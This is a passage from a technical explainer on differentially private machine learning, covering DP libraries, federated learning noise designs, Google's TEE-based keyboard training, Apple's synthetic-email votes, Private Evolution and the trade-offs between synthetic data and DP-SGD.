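With Opacus, the training loop can look the same as before. The developer passes the model, optimiser and data loader to a "privacy engine", which returns versions that compute per-example gradients, add noise and draw Poisson batches. With ghost clipping, the engine also replaces the loss. Opacus rejects models that contain batch normalisation. By default it wraps the model in another object, which can confuse programs that check the model's type or load its saved parameters. Version 1.6.0, released in May 2026, can leave the model unwrapped, according to Opacus' *Releases*. It also supports lower-precision arithmetic and splitting a model across GPUs, and it fixed an error in how Opacus calculated ε when the clipping limit changed during training.

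JAX-Privacy has separate components for choosing batches, clipping, adding noise, accounting and testing. Its clipping function replaces JAX's ordinary gradient function and reports the sensitivity, so the noise matches the clipping limit. It processes a chosen number of examples in parallel instead of using ghost clipping, which its developers consider hard to verify. In their tests on a consumer graphics card, transformers trained at 62% to 75% of the normal speed and convolutional networks at 41% to 50%. Developers who want less control can use a simpler interface for Keras, a high-level framework. *JAX-Privacy* says shuffling "invalidates the privacy guarantee", but the library leaves the choice of sampling method to the developer.

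Many developers of language models use Hugging Face's Trainer instead of writing their own training loop. JetBrains Research's *DPTrainer*, released in 2026, connects Trainer to Opacus. It replaces the data loader, wraps the model and optimiser, and saves the privacy loss with each checkpoint so that a restarted run does not count from zero. DPTrainer's default δ is 1/n, which is higher than usually advised, so developers should set a lower one.

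These tools reduce the amount of new code, but that code still needs checking. If the code omits clipping or adds too little noise, the model usually gets better, so nothing looks wrong. Other errors can leave weights untrained. *The DP-LoRA silent corruption* (Imran Ahamed, 2026) describes six LoRA fine-tuning runs in which the loss fell and the reported ε rose as expected, but the one adapter weight the researcher checked still had its initial value. The researcher had attached Opacus before moving the model to the GPU. Comparing a few weights before and after the first step can catch this error.

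Ahamed also recommends turning off Poisson sampling, because empty batches can crash GPT-2's code. The alternative, which Ahamed calls a valid form of DP-SGD, is valid only if the privacy analysis is made for that kind of sampling. Padding the empty batches avoids the crash and keeps the original privacy guarantee.

### How unchanged is training on privatised records?

With local privacy, the privacy code runs on users' devices rather than in the training code. Post-processing the noisy records doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, so the developer can shuffle them, train for any number of epochs, try hundreds of settings and restart failed runs without a privacy accountant.

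Reshetova and colleagues describe training on privatised records as "effectively indistinguishable" from training without privacy, and note that developers can use existing software for entropic optimal transport. The description is accurate for the gradient code, but the comparison is with a GAN that already uses the entropic loss. A developer with an ordinary GAN or diffusion program still has to replace the loss.

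The new loss also needs a formula for the probability that a clean record turns into a given noisy one. The formula is simple for Laplace or Gaussian noise on pixels. For text that DP-BART has rewritten, no practical formula exists, because many different noise values can lead to the same sentence. Ordinary code can train a language model on those sentences, but the model will learn to write like DP-BART rather than like the users.

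Routine image processing can break the match between the loss and the noise. For example, shrinking a picture by averaging blocks of four pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, and Laplace noise no longer has a Laplace distribution. The developer has to remove such steps from the program or move them to the user's device, to run before it adds the noise.

Validation is a bigger problem because the held-out records are noisy too. With Laplace noise of scale 8 on the handwritten digits, the noise alone adds about 100,000 to the squared distance between a generated digit and a held-out record, and this figure typically varies by about 8,000 from record to record. The squared distance between two clean pictures is at most 3,136. The developer can therefore learn almost nothing from one record about whether a generated picture is good, and has to average over thousands. Unlimited tuning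 is less useful when the developer can barely tell which settings work best. Reshetova and colleagues could compare their generated digits with clean ones, but a company that collects only privatised records cannot.

A developer can add the same noise to the generated records and compare them with the held-out records. This detects large errors but misses any detail the noise hides. Similar public data can help with tuning, although the best settings for public photos may not suit the users' photos.

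Under local privacy, nobody can clean the dataset by looking at it. Google filtered VaultGemma's training data to remove unsafe text, some personal information and passages from the evaluation tests. Filters like these don't work on heavily noised records, so they would have to run on each device. Staff also can't see whether users sent screenshots instead of photos, or whether the app turned every picture sideways. The company may collect months of useless records before anyone notices such a bug, and asking users to send their data again would use up more of their privacy budgets.

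## Training across users' devices: the federated options

In federated learning, a service provider coordinates many devices to train a shared model on the data they hold. In the original form, which Google introduced in 2016, phones compute changes to the model and send those instead of their users' messages. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has used federated learning for next-word prediction and emoji suggestions on Android, and Apple for speech recognition in Siri. A developer who chooses federated learning still has to decide who adds the noise, which determines how much users must trust the server.

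### One round of training

Ponomareva and colleagues describe federated averaging, one of the most popular algorithms. Each round works as follows:

1. The server picks a cohort of available devices, often several thousand, and sends them the current model.
2. Each device trains its copy on its own data with ordinary SGD.
3. The device subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and uploads the difference, called its update.
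4. The server averages the updates and uses the average to change the shared model.

For a per-user guarantee, each device also clips its update to length C before uploading it, as in DP-FedAvg. This method counts each device as a separate user, so someone with a phone and a tablet counts as two.

A model update can reveal the data it was computed from, so keeping the raw data on the phone does not make it private. If a phone takes one gradient step on one photo and the model's first layer is linear, every row of that layer's update is a multiple of the photo, so the server can read the photo from the update. In many language models, the update changes the input vectors only of words in the user's text, so the server learns which words the user typed. Training on more examples mixes them together and makes recovery harder, but it sets no limit on what an attacker can recover.

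The finished model can also leak training data. Patel, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees*, point out that federated training does not stop a diffusion model from memorising training images and reproducing them. Hiding the updates from the server would not prevent this either.

### Five ways to add the noise

In two of the five designs below, devices upload records instead of updates. In one, they privatise the records before uploading them. In the other, they encrypt the records and upload them to trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware that hides data from the machine's operator and lets outsiders verify which program is running.

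| Design | Who adds the noise | What the server's operator can see | When a device connects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the server | The server, to the sum of the updates | The sum without noise, and often every update | In each round it joins |
| Fully noised updates | Each device, enough to protect its own update | Noisy updates | In each round it joins |
| Shares of noise | Each device, a small part of the total | The noisy sum | Several times in each round it joins |
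| Privatised records | Each device, to its records | Noisy records | Once |
| Encrypted records | A program inside a TEE | The noisy model, if the hardware is secure | Once |

Adding the noise on the server is ordinary central DP, which gives the best accuracy for a given ε but does not protect users' data from the company that runs the server.

If each device fully noises its own update, users no longer have to trust the server, but the noise becomes overwhelming. With 6,500 devices in a round, the sum contains 6,500 separate noise vectors instead of one, so its noise is √6,500 ≈ 81 times as large. To restore the signal-to-noise ratio, the server would need about 6,500² ≈ 42 million devices in every round. Ponomareva and colleagues call this design "currently not practical" for phones if the guarantee has to cover everything a user contributed. The design can work if the participants are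 organisations. For example, a hospital with thousands of patients can run DP-SGD on its own records, with the patient as the privacy unit, before it sends anything.

Devices can avoid most of this extra noise with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of their messages. In a common version, every pair of devices agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each message looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum. If each of m devices also adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²C²/m, the sum contains noise with variance σ²C², as if a trusted server had added it. In a cohort of 6,500, each device's noise has only 1/81 of the total standard deviation. This would do little to protect an individual update if the server could see it, but secure aggregation prevents that.

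This arrangement, called distributed DP, is fragile. When a phone loses its connection, its share of the noise is lost too. If a fifth of the cohort drops out, the noise is about 11% smaller than planned, and Ponomareva and colleagues warn that such a loss can weaken the guarantee without anyone noticing. The protocol also requires several exchanges of messages per round. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) describes a worse problem, in which a dishonest server fills the cohort with fake devices that add no noise. If 99% of the devices are fake, the noise that protects the real ones falls to a tenth of its intended size.

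Privatised records avoid both problems because each record's protection does not depend on what other devices do. However, privatising the records removes much of their detail, and entropic GAN training can only partly recover it.

### How much data the devices send

A model with 10 million parameters takes up 40 MB at 4 bytes per parameter, so a phone downloads 40 MB and uploads 40 MB in every round it joins. A noisy 28 × 28 image takes up about 3 KB, and the phone sends it once. With 6,500 devices per round, 3,000 rounds produce 19.5 million updates, or about 780 TB of uploads. The same number of noisy images would take up about 60 GB.

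The advantage shrinks as records get larger. A 12-megapixel colour photo has 36 million values, so its noisy version would take 144 MB at 4 bytes per value. Ordinary image compression would not help much, because it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar and the noise destroys that similarity. Devices would have to shrink such photos before adding noise, which they should do anyway to reduce sensitivity. An encrypted record takes less data to send, because the phone can compress it before encrypting it.

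The update each device sends gets larger as the model does. Ponomareva and colleagues put the practical limit for production systems that train on phones at less than 100 million parameters. At that size, one update would be about 400 MB. Developers can compress updates or train only a small adapter, but the phone still has to store and run the whole model. If the aim is to produce a synthetic dataset, devices can send much less data, such as votes on synthetic examples.

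### Correlated noise for devices that cannot be sampled

DP-SGD gets much of its privacy from random sampling. A server that trains on phones cannot sample this way, because it has to take whichever phones are available. Phones usually take part only while they are charging, idle and on an unmetered network. Some are available every night and others hardly ever, so no phone has a known probability of joining a round.

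DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) needs no random sampling. With plain SGD on the server, the model after t rounds depends on the sum of all the updates. If the noise in each round is independent, the noise in this sum grows with √t. DP-FTRL instead adds noise in each round that partly cancels the noise from earlier rounds.

*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) writes this with matrices. Let G have one row per round, containing the sum of that round's clipped updates, and let Z contain independent Gaussian noise. The server releases

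Ĝ = G + H⁻¹Z,

where the matrix H determines how the noise in different rounds is related. If H is the identity matrix, the noise is independent and the method is the same as DP-SGD, as *It's My Data Too* (2025) notes. Multiplying both sides by H gives HĜ = HG + Z. This is an ordinary Gaussian mechanism applied to HG, and Ĝ follows from it by post-processing. The amount of noise therefore depends on how much one device can change HG.

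Suppose the noise in round t is zₜ − 0.9zₜ₋₁, where each z has a standard deviation of 1. After 100 rounds, the total contains z₁₀₀ plus a tenth of each earlier z, so its standard deviation is about 1.4, compared with 10 for independent noise. But the subtraction makes each update easier to uncover, because later rounds contain information about the noise that hid it. A device that joins once can change HG by up to 1/√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.3 times C, instead of C. Scaling up the noise to match raises the total's standard deviation to about 3.2, which is still less than a third of that for independent noise.

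The result also depends on how often a device takes part and how long it waits in between. A device can change HG by about 3.2 times C if it joins two rounds that are far apart, and by 4.5 times C if it joins two rounds in a row. The server can control both how often devices join and how long they wait, for example by making each phone wait several days before it joins again. The guarantee holds even if it is known who took part in which round.

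Developers choose H by numerical optimisation for the expected number of rounds and the expected gaps. The server also has to remember information about earlier noise, which creates a new weakness. Takagi and Hasegawa explain that a dishonest server could repeat a round with a different cohort of fake devices, subtract their known updates to work out the noise, and use its correlation with earlier noise to uncover real updates from earlier rounds. Standard secure aggregation protocols also cannot spread correlated noise across devices efficiently, so DP-FTRL has usually required trust in the server.

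### Google's keyboard models

Google has now moved this training into TEEs. In September 2026, Daly and colleagues described a system that trains language models for Gboard, the Android keyboard, and is already in production. Phones no longer compute updates. The system works in four steps:

1. The developer publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the training program and identifies the exact software that may run it.
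2. The phone checks that the log contains both the policy and the software of the key service, which manages the encryption keys. It then encrypts its training examples and uploads them.
3. The key service, which itself runs in TEEs, gives the decryption keys only to TEEs that run the software in the policy.
4. One TEE runs the training program, passes parts of the work to others and releases only models trained with DP-FTRL noise.

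Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that the public log also prevents the company from showing different policies to different users. They describe an earlier use of the same infrastructure, in which a language model inside a TEE sorted transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic and released only noisy totals.

The key service also guards against repeated rounds. Suppose the program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. A new TEE may restart from the encrypted state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because rerunning round 200 would release a second version of its model with different noise. Takagi and Hasegawa propose another defence: randomly chosen phones check the server's records in every round. They calculate that a forged record has about a one in 100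 million chance of passing.

Collecting the data first lets far more people contribute. For a Japanese model, the old system ran 3,000 rounds over 38 days with 6,500 phones per round. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but finished none. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. This should also make the model more representative, since the old system favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular times.

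The program can also arrange the uploads in the best order for privacy, so that each one waits as long as possible before it is used again. Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on an English model after 5,000 rounds, again with 6,500 phones per round:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that any phone's data joined | 8 | 3 |
| Shortest gap between those rounds | 561 | 1,822 |
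| Noise multiplier needed for a zCDP of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new system had 11.8 million uploads, enough for about 1,800 rounds without repetition, so 5,000 rounds needed three passes. It gave the same guarantee with little more than half the noise. The figure of 9.54 is calculated; in the actual run, the old system used a multiplier of 7.38 and had a weaker guarantee. The comparison somewhat understates the improvement, because longer gaps also allow an H that does less damage to the model at the same noise multiplier.

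Google then tested an English model from the new system on real users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model, a figure Google recalculated for the same type of mechanism. Training took three weeks instead of two months. Google found no meaningful difference in typing speed or in how often users changed the keyboard's suggestions.

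At δ = 10⁻⁸, the standard conversion turns these zCDP values into ε ≈ 4.2 for the new model and ε ≈ 7.5 for the old one. The new model's zCDP value is a third of the old one's, but its ε is more than half as large because ε depends mainly on the square root of the zCDP value. The ε of 4.2 covers everything a phone uploaded during one training run. If Google trained a second model on the same person's data with the same budget, the total would be ε ≈ 6.1.

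These results make TEEs the most convincing of the five designs for phones. TEEs offer the accuracy of central noise without requiring users to trust the operator with raw data. Phones also connect only once. The live test used millions of real users, while most evidence on private generative models comes from small public datasets.

### The limits of training in TEEs

So far, Google has trained models with at most 10 million parameters this way, a hundredth the size of VaultGemma. The experiments ran on as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models will need TEEs with graphics processors and faster communication between machines. Running a model is easier than training one, and Cheu and colleagues have already run a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma inside a TEE.

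Better hardware will not remove the effect of model size on noise. The noise vector for a model with a billion parameters has ten times the norm of one for a model with 10 million, so the larger model needs many more phones per round. With a fixed number of uploads, larger cohorts use up the data sooner. The required noise jumps whenever the schedule has to use some phone's data one more time, so Daly and colleagues recommend stopping just before a jump. Their Japanese run went slightly past one, running for 3,000 rounds with enough uploads for about 2,740 without repetition.

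The main security concern is side channels, indirect signals that can reveal what happens inside a TEE. Cheu and colleagues list the lengths of encrypted records, the timing of programs and their patterns of memory access. They say their system does not yet protect against these leaks. They also assume that the chip's manufacturer does not collude with the company running the server. If an attacker broke the hardware, the uploads would expose what people had typed.

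Expiring keys limit this danger. In one example, the key service deletes the decryption keys after 30 days, so waiting longer for uploads leaves less time for training. Outsiders cannot verify the deletion, but they can verify which program reads the data, provided someone examines the published code and checks that it adds the right noise.

The operator can also see which encrypted uploads the program reads in each round, though not what they contain, so the system's privacy guarantee cannot include any amplification from sampling. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads verifiably, or reading more of them than the program needs, so that the operator could not tell which ones it used. Either change would give a smaller ε for the same noise.

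### Sharing noisy images and finishing them locally

Hospitals are in a different position from phone users. Each has thousands of images, and each may want a generator that suits its own patients. For such organisations, Patel and colleagues combine one upload of privatised images with private training on site. Their method uses the fact that adding noise to an image destroys fine texture before overall layout:

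1. Each organisation clips its images to length C and applies the first t₀ steps of the usual diffusion noise. It uploads the results once.
2. The server trains a shared diffusion model that generates new images with this much noise still in them.
3. Each organisation trains its own small model to remove the remaining noise, using its clean images. It never shares this model.
4. To create an image, the organisation takes a noisy one from the shared model and finishes it with its own.

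The shared model therefore does not have to recover clean images from noisy ones, the hardest part of training on privatised records. The organisations can learn the missing details from the clean images they hold. A phone with a few dozen photos could not learn them well.

In a 2026 lecture with the same title as the paper, Patel (2026) gives the local DP guarantee for each image as

ε = 2C²/σ² + C√(8 ln(1/δ)) / σ,

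where σ is the standard deviation of the noise relative to the clipped image. With C = 10 and 690 of the usual 1,000 noise steps, ε is 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This corresponds to σ ≈ 11 for every pixel value, while no two clipped images are more than 20 apart. By the rough limit for Gaussian deconvolution, 60,000 such images reveal only patterns longer than about 21. The shared model can thus learn little more than average colours and layouts, and the digits it generates are indeed unrecognisable until an organisation finishes them.

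The final version of the paper appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. A published summary of *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* gives the following average FIDs (lower is better), with ε = 10 per image for the shared model:

| Training | CIFAR-10 (small photos) | Coloured MNIST (digits) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled, without privacy | 16.95 | 1.66 | 12.71 |
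| Each organisation alone | 28.16 | 4.09 | 32.40 |
| With the shared model | 27.82 | 3.26 | 23.10 |

Sharing helped considerably with faces, somewhat with digits and hardly at all with small photos. It helped most with the kinds of image that an organisation had few of, lowering the FID for such faces from 41.38 to 28.09. The benefit on CIFAR-10 grew when the researchers split the same number of images among more organisations, from 4 to 128.

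The 2025 version reported a much larger benefit on CIFAR-10, where sharing reduced the FID for rare classes from 23.67 to 17.31. But its guarantee was ε = 45 for each pixel, and the same formula gives an ε of more than 50,000 for a whole photo with maximum contrast. In the final version, with ε = 10 per image, the FID for rare classes fell only from 36.44 to 35.78. The experiments differ, but these results suggest that much of the early benefit depended on weak privacy.

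The summary also reports an average FID of 6.96 on ordinary MNIST, compared with 33.73 for a federated diffusion model trained with DP-SGD at the same ε. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage. Dockhorn and colleagues' central model reached 23.4 at ε = 1, so the DP-SGD baseline was probably far from the best possible, although it may have had less data. More importantly, every image from the DP-SGD model is private, while the new method's images pass through a local model trained without noise.

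In *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees*, attacks on the shared model were no better than guessing at identifying its training images. The paper also reports strong protection against image reconstruction. The guarantee covers the uploads and the shared model, but not the finished images, which may reproduce a patient's scan that the local model has memorised. A hospital can use those images internally, but to publish them with a DP guarantee, it would also have to train its local model with DP-SGD. The ε of 10 is per image, so a patient with five scans has a total of up to 50.

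For larger images, *Personalized Federated Training of Latent Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* proposes training on compressed representations instead of pixels, to limit the damage from the noise.

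## Making a private synthetic dataset first

A developer can first use a DP procedure to turn the users' data into artificial records, then train any model on those records with ordinary code. The final model's training does not have to be private.

Synthetic data gets its privacy protection entirely from the DP procedure that generates it. A generator trained without DP can memorise a patient's record and reproduce it, and Ponomareva and colleagues warn that many people wrongly assume synthetic data is safe in itself.

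### Two stages, one guarantee

A procedure M first reads the private dataset and outputs a synthetic dataset S. A training program f then reads S and outputs a model f(S). For any set of possible models, the probability that f(S) is in the set is the probability that S is one of the datasets that f turns into a model in that set. M's privacy guarantee already limits how much one user can change that probability, so the model has the same ε and δ as the synthetic dataset. The same ε and δ also cover any number of models trained on S, taken together.

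The argument fails if the second stage uses the real data again. If the developer mixes some real messages into the training set, or picks the best of 20 models by testing them on real messages, that step has its own privacy loss. Making a second synthetic dataset from the same users' data also adds to the total privacy loss. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend tracking where each synthetic dataset goes.

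Record-level privatisation also relies on post-processing, but it needs far more noise because each record has to be private on its own. A synthetic record doesn't correspond to any one user, so the developer can set the noise once for the whole dataset. Synthetic messages also read like real ones, so the later model doesn't need a loss that corrects for noise. But the first stage has to run on the raw data, which can be done by a company that users trust or a program inside a TEE. In some designs, the data stays on users' devices and only noisy votes leave them.

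### Sampling from a privately fine-tuned generator

The most direct method is to fine-tune a public language or diffusion model with DP-SGD, sample as many records as the project needs, and then delete the generator or restrict access to it. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, this gives the best synthetic text if there is enough private data and computing power. It typically needs at least tens of thousands of privacy units. A large app has more users than that, but few projects could find that many hospitals if each hospital were one unit.

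The developer still has to deal with large batches, clipping and privacy accounting, but only once, when training the generator. A company could fine-tune a small generator privately and use its output to train a much larger production model whose size or software rules out DP-SGD. Sampling more records doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it also adds no information about the users, so a rare complaint that the generator never learned will be missing however many records the company samples.

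For tables, developers mostly use an older family of methods that count how often combinations of a few columns occur, add noise to the counts and build artificial rows that match the noisy counts. With 10 age groups and 100 diagnoses, there are 1,000 counts, and one patient changes only one of them, by 1. The artificial rows can be inaccurate for combinations that the method did not count.

### Private Evolution

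Private Evolution produces synthetic data without training anything. Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*, introduced it for images. It needs a public model that can do two things: generate random examples and generate variations of a given example. Each round works as follows:

1. The public model supplies a set of candidates. In the first round it generates them without any private data.
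2. An embedding network converts the candidates and the private records into lists of numbers, so that similar items are close together.
3. Each private record gives one vote to the nearest candidate.
4. The program adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts and selects candidates with high noisy counts.
5. The public model generates variations of the selected candidates for the next round.

*Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) writes the noisy counts as

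H̃ = Σₓ e_nn(x) + N(0, σ²I),

where nn(x) is the position of the candidate nearest to record x, and e_nn(x) is a list with a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else. Adding or removing one record changes one count by 1, so the sensitivity is 1 even if the record is a large photo or a long email.

Suppose a company has 1,000 private messages from 1,000 users, and the public model has proposed five candidates. The company adds noise with σ = 10 to each candidate's count and discards every candidate whose noisy count is below 30.

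| Candidate | Votes | Noise | Noisy count | Copies in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your parcel arrives on Tuesday | 520 | +7 | 527 | 5 |
| Can we move the meeting to 3 pm? | 310 | −12 | 298 | 3 |
| Happy birthday! See you tonight | 150 | +4 | 154 | 2 |
| My test results came back | 20 | −9 | 11 | 0 |
| The ship leaves harbour at dawn | 0 | +14 | 14 | 0 |

The three remaining counts add up to 979, so the parcel message gets about 54% of the places in the next round, the meeting 30% and the birthday 16%. The public model then rewrites the copies, so one parcel message might become "Your order is out for delivery". The same 1,000 messages vote again on the new versions, and over several rounds the candidates become more like what users write.

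This round has ε ≈ 0.48 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Ten such rounds have a combined ε of about 1.57. A user who had written 50 of the messages could move the counts by 50. The company could give each of those messages 1/50 of a vote to keep the same guarantee for that user.

The cutoff is necessary because noise can raise the count of a candidate that nobody's data resembles. With σ = 10, a candidate without votes has about a 0.13% chance of passing a cutoff of 30, so about 13 of 10,000 such candidates would pass. But the cutoff also removed the message about test results, which was the closest match for 20 real messages.

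The public model can be a commercial service, because its provider sees only the candidates and which of them the noisy votes selected. Lin and colleagues designed the method to work with providers that users don't trust, but they ran the models themselves in their experiments.

### How far the public model can reach

Private Evolution works very well when the public model already generates data similar to the private data. For CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photos, Lin and colleagues used a generator trained on the public photo collection ImageNet. They reached an FID of 7.87 at ε = 0.67, while the best earlier method, which fine-tuned an ImageNet model with DP-SGD, needed ε = 32 for a similar score. The method can also work with very little data. They applied it to sets of only 100 high-resolution images, using Stable Diffusion as the public model.

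On medical images, by contrast, fine-tuning with DP-SGD did better. Lin and colleagues used the same ImageNet generator to imitate Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting the spread of breast cancer. A classifier trained on their synthetic images was 79.6% accurate at ε = 7.58. Images from a generator fine-tuned with DP-SGD had given 91.1% at ε = 10, a slightly weaker privacy guarantee. Fine-tuning can teach a model what tissue looks like, whereas voting only selects among images the model can already produce.

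*Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (McMillan, Talwar and Zhou, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through theory. As with optimal transport GANs, the worst-case error falls very slowly in high dimensions, at about n^(−1/d) for n records and embeddings of d numbers. The paper proves a better rate of about n^(−1/k) if the public model's outputs vary in only k ways. It estimates this effective dimension at about 15 for common text generators and about 150 for images. Even with k = 15, halving the error bound takes about 33,000 times as many records, so the bound explains only part of the method's success.

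The proof also requires that variations of a candidate have a reasonable chance of being closer to the private data than the candidate itself. If every variation of the current candidates is farther away, the method keeps selecting the originals and stops improving, even if a longer series of changes would have reached the data.

The selection step can fail even with a good public model. Suppose 900 messages about deliveries split their votes evenly among three similar candidates, and 100 messages about an illness all vote for a fourth. If the program keeps the top three, it drops the illness candidate, even though 100 votes is far above the noise. McMillan and colleagues prove that both ranking and random selection can miss a constant fraction of the groups in a dataset. Their alternative, GAPE, uses the distances between candidates and provably finds groups that are far apart and large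 enough, with the required size growing with √n. On real text, it was competitive with earlier versions and covered more of the private data in several settings, but the benefit varied with the dataset, the quality measure and the privacy budget.

### Votes from users' devices

The company can send the candidates to users' devices, and each device can add noise to its own list of votes before replying, so the company sees neither the private messages nor the true votes. This is local DP, but a vote is much easier to privatise than a record. Replacing one vote with another changes two entries by 1, so the ℓ2 sensitivity is √2 ≈ 1.4, compared with 56 for the 28 × 28 pictures in the earlier example of record-level privatisation.

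Local voting still needs many users. To keep ε ≈ 0.48, each device has to add noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to every entry. With 1,000 devices, the noise in each total has a standard deviation of about 450, nearly as large as the 520 votes for the parcel message. With a million devices, it is about 14,000, or 1.4% of the votes. The three most popular candidates would then stand out, but the message about test results, with 2% of the votes, would not. A trusted server would still add noise with a standard deviation of only 10. Secure aggregation can bring the total noise from devices close to this level.

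In *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2026), each participant uses its own texts to vote on synthetic ones. Each text gives one vote to each of its K nearest synthetic neighbours in the same category, and the participant adds Gaussian noise to its own totals. One text can change K totals, so the sensitivity is √K. If the guarantee covers single texts, the method suits organisations better than phones. With ten hospitals, for example, the noise in the sum is about three times that of one hospital, and each hospital can contribute thousands of votes.

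PrE-Text (Hou et al., 2024) adapts Private Evolution to text on users' devices. Devices vote on synthetic texts over several rounds, and a large public language model then generates a larger training set from the texts with the most votes. POPri, a 2025 successor, uses the devices' noisy feedback to fine-tune the language model toward texts that resemble users' own. The feedback is already private, so this fine-tuning needs no DP-SGD. In its developers' tests, POPri's synthetic text was more useful than PrE-Text's.

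### Apple's votes on synthetic emails

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (Apple, April 2025) describes a system of this kind for improving features such as email summaries without collecting emails. A language model writes many synthetic messages on different topics, such as an invitation to play tennis. Apple sends their embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a small sample of recent emails and sends Apple a noisy report of which synthetic message is closest. Apple learns only which messages devices choose most often. It can use those messages for training or testing, or replace "tennis" with another sport and run another round.

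The noise works like that in Apple's system for finding popular prompts for Genmoji, its custom emoji, where devices use a form of randomised response. Enough of the answers are random that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it. Apple does not attach an IP address or account identifier to the reports. But it gives no ε for either system and does not report how much the synthetic emails improved its models, so outsiders cannot judge the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. At the time, Apple was using the method in beta software and planned to extend it to email summaries for users who share analytics.

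It is unclear whether Apple still runs the email votes. Apple's *Apple Intelligence & Privacy*, dated September 2026, says only that the company may use privacy-preserving techniques to learn about aggregate trends from devices that share analytics. It doesn't mention synthetic emails or votes.

Apple has begun to train on real user data. In January, *Datasets used for Apple's generative AI systems and services* (Apple, 2026) still stated that Apple did not use people's private data or interactions to train its foundation models. In September, Apple began asking users of the new Siri in iOS 27 to share text and audio to improve those models, as Miller (2026) reports in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*. If they agree, Apple can store and review what they say to Siri, Dictation and Translate, according to its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. Apple links this data to a random identifier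 that changes several times an hour instead of to an account. This makes it harder to connect a person's requests, but it is not differential privacy.

The new programme covers requests to Siri, not emails, so it doesn't show that the votes failed. It may reflect a limitation of voting, though. Apple can learn from votes which of its own guesses are close to what people write, but not how people phrase a request that nobody at Apple thought of.

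### Synthetic data or direct private training

At the same ε, either approach could give the better model. DP-SGD only has to preserve what one model needs, while a synthetic dataset may have to serve many purposes, some of them unknown when the developer creates it. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore consider useful synthetic data harder to produce than a single private model. But synthetic data can contain knowledge from a public model much larger than the one the developer wants to train.

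In the PrE-Text experiments on data held on users' devices, small language models trained on the synthetic text did better than small models trained on the devices with DP at the same ε, both at ε = 1.29 and at ε = 7.58. With the synthetic-text method, the devices also sent about 100 times less data per round. Part of the advantage probably came from the large public model that wrote the text. The result may not hold for a company that can run DP-SGD on a central server with very large batches.

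For central training, *SoK* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of making synthetic images, using photos of faces and skin conditions as well as chest X-rays. Classifiers trained on images from advanced diffusion models could offer a better balance of accuracy and privacy than classifiers trained on the real images with DP-SGD. Some also worked better for underrepresented groups. However, the study measured privacy by how well attackers could tell which images were in the training data, and several of the generators had no DP guarantee, so these results do not show that synthetic data outperforms DP-SGD at equal ε.

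### What the developer gains and gives up

The main practical advantage is that staff can read the synthetic messages, label them, remove unsafe ones and notice faults such as messages in the wrong language. With record-level privatisation, nobody at the company can do this, and with DP-SGD the company has to restrict access to the raw data. The developer can also keep the synthetic dataset, share it with other teams and tune later models on it without further privacy accounting.

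A fixed dataset also gives attackers less to work with than a published generator, which they can prompt thousands of times to make it reveal memorised text. The developer can search the dataset for phone numbers or near-copies of real messages before releasing it. Publishing a model trained on the synthetic data instead may be safer still. Chung and colleagues found that releasing a classifier often gave a better trade-off than releasing the synthetic images for the more varied datasets, but for chest X-rays releasing the images was sometimes less risky.

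Like DP-SGD, Private Evolution does worst on rare cases. Its synthetic data can leave out groups of 20 or even 100 people, as in the examples above. A model trained on that data may work well for parcel messages and badly for medical ones, even if the medical ones matter more. Collecting data from more users helps, because a group that makes up 2% of the data then receives more votes while the central noise stays the same.

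Relying on a public model is another weakness. As with private fine-tuning, the guarantee does not cover that model's pretraining data. The synthetic text may also have the model's style instead of the users'. Some fields have no suitable public model. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (Lin, Baltrusaitis and Wang, 2025) shows that Private Evolution can use computer-graphics programs and physics simulators instead of a public model, or combine them with one. This helps only where a simulator for the right kind of data already exists.

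Quality scores can miss these problems. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that synthetic images with a good FID can be poor training data for a classifier, and vice versa. Synthetic tables that reproduce general trends can still give wrong answers in a particular statistical test. A developer should therefore train the kind of model that the project will use, not a small substitute, and compare its errors across groups of users. The most informative test uses real held-out records, but its scores depend on private data, so the developer has to either keep them internal or add noise and count the privacy loss.

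## Comparing and checking the privacy guarantees

An ε of 8 from DP-SGD and an ε of 8 from privatising data on a user's device are different guarantees. They limit what different observers can learn, and they usually cover different amounts of data and define neighbouring datasets differently. A bug in the code can break either guarantee, so a developer has to test the code as well as calculate ε.

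### Two guarantees with ε = 8

With DP-SGD, ε = 8 limits what outsiders can learn from the trained model, but not what the company can learn from the raw data it holds. With record-level privatisation, the same ε also limits what the company can learn from each record.

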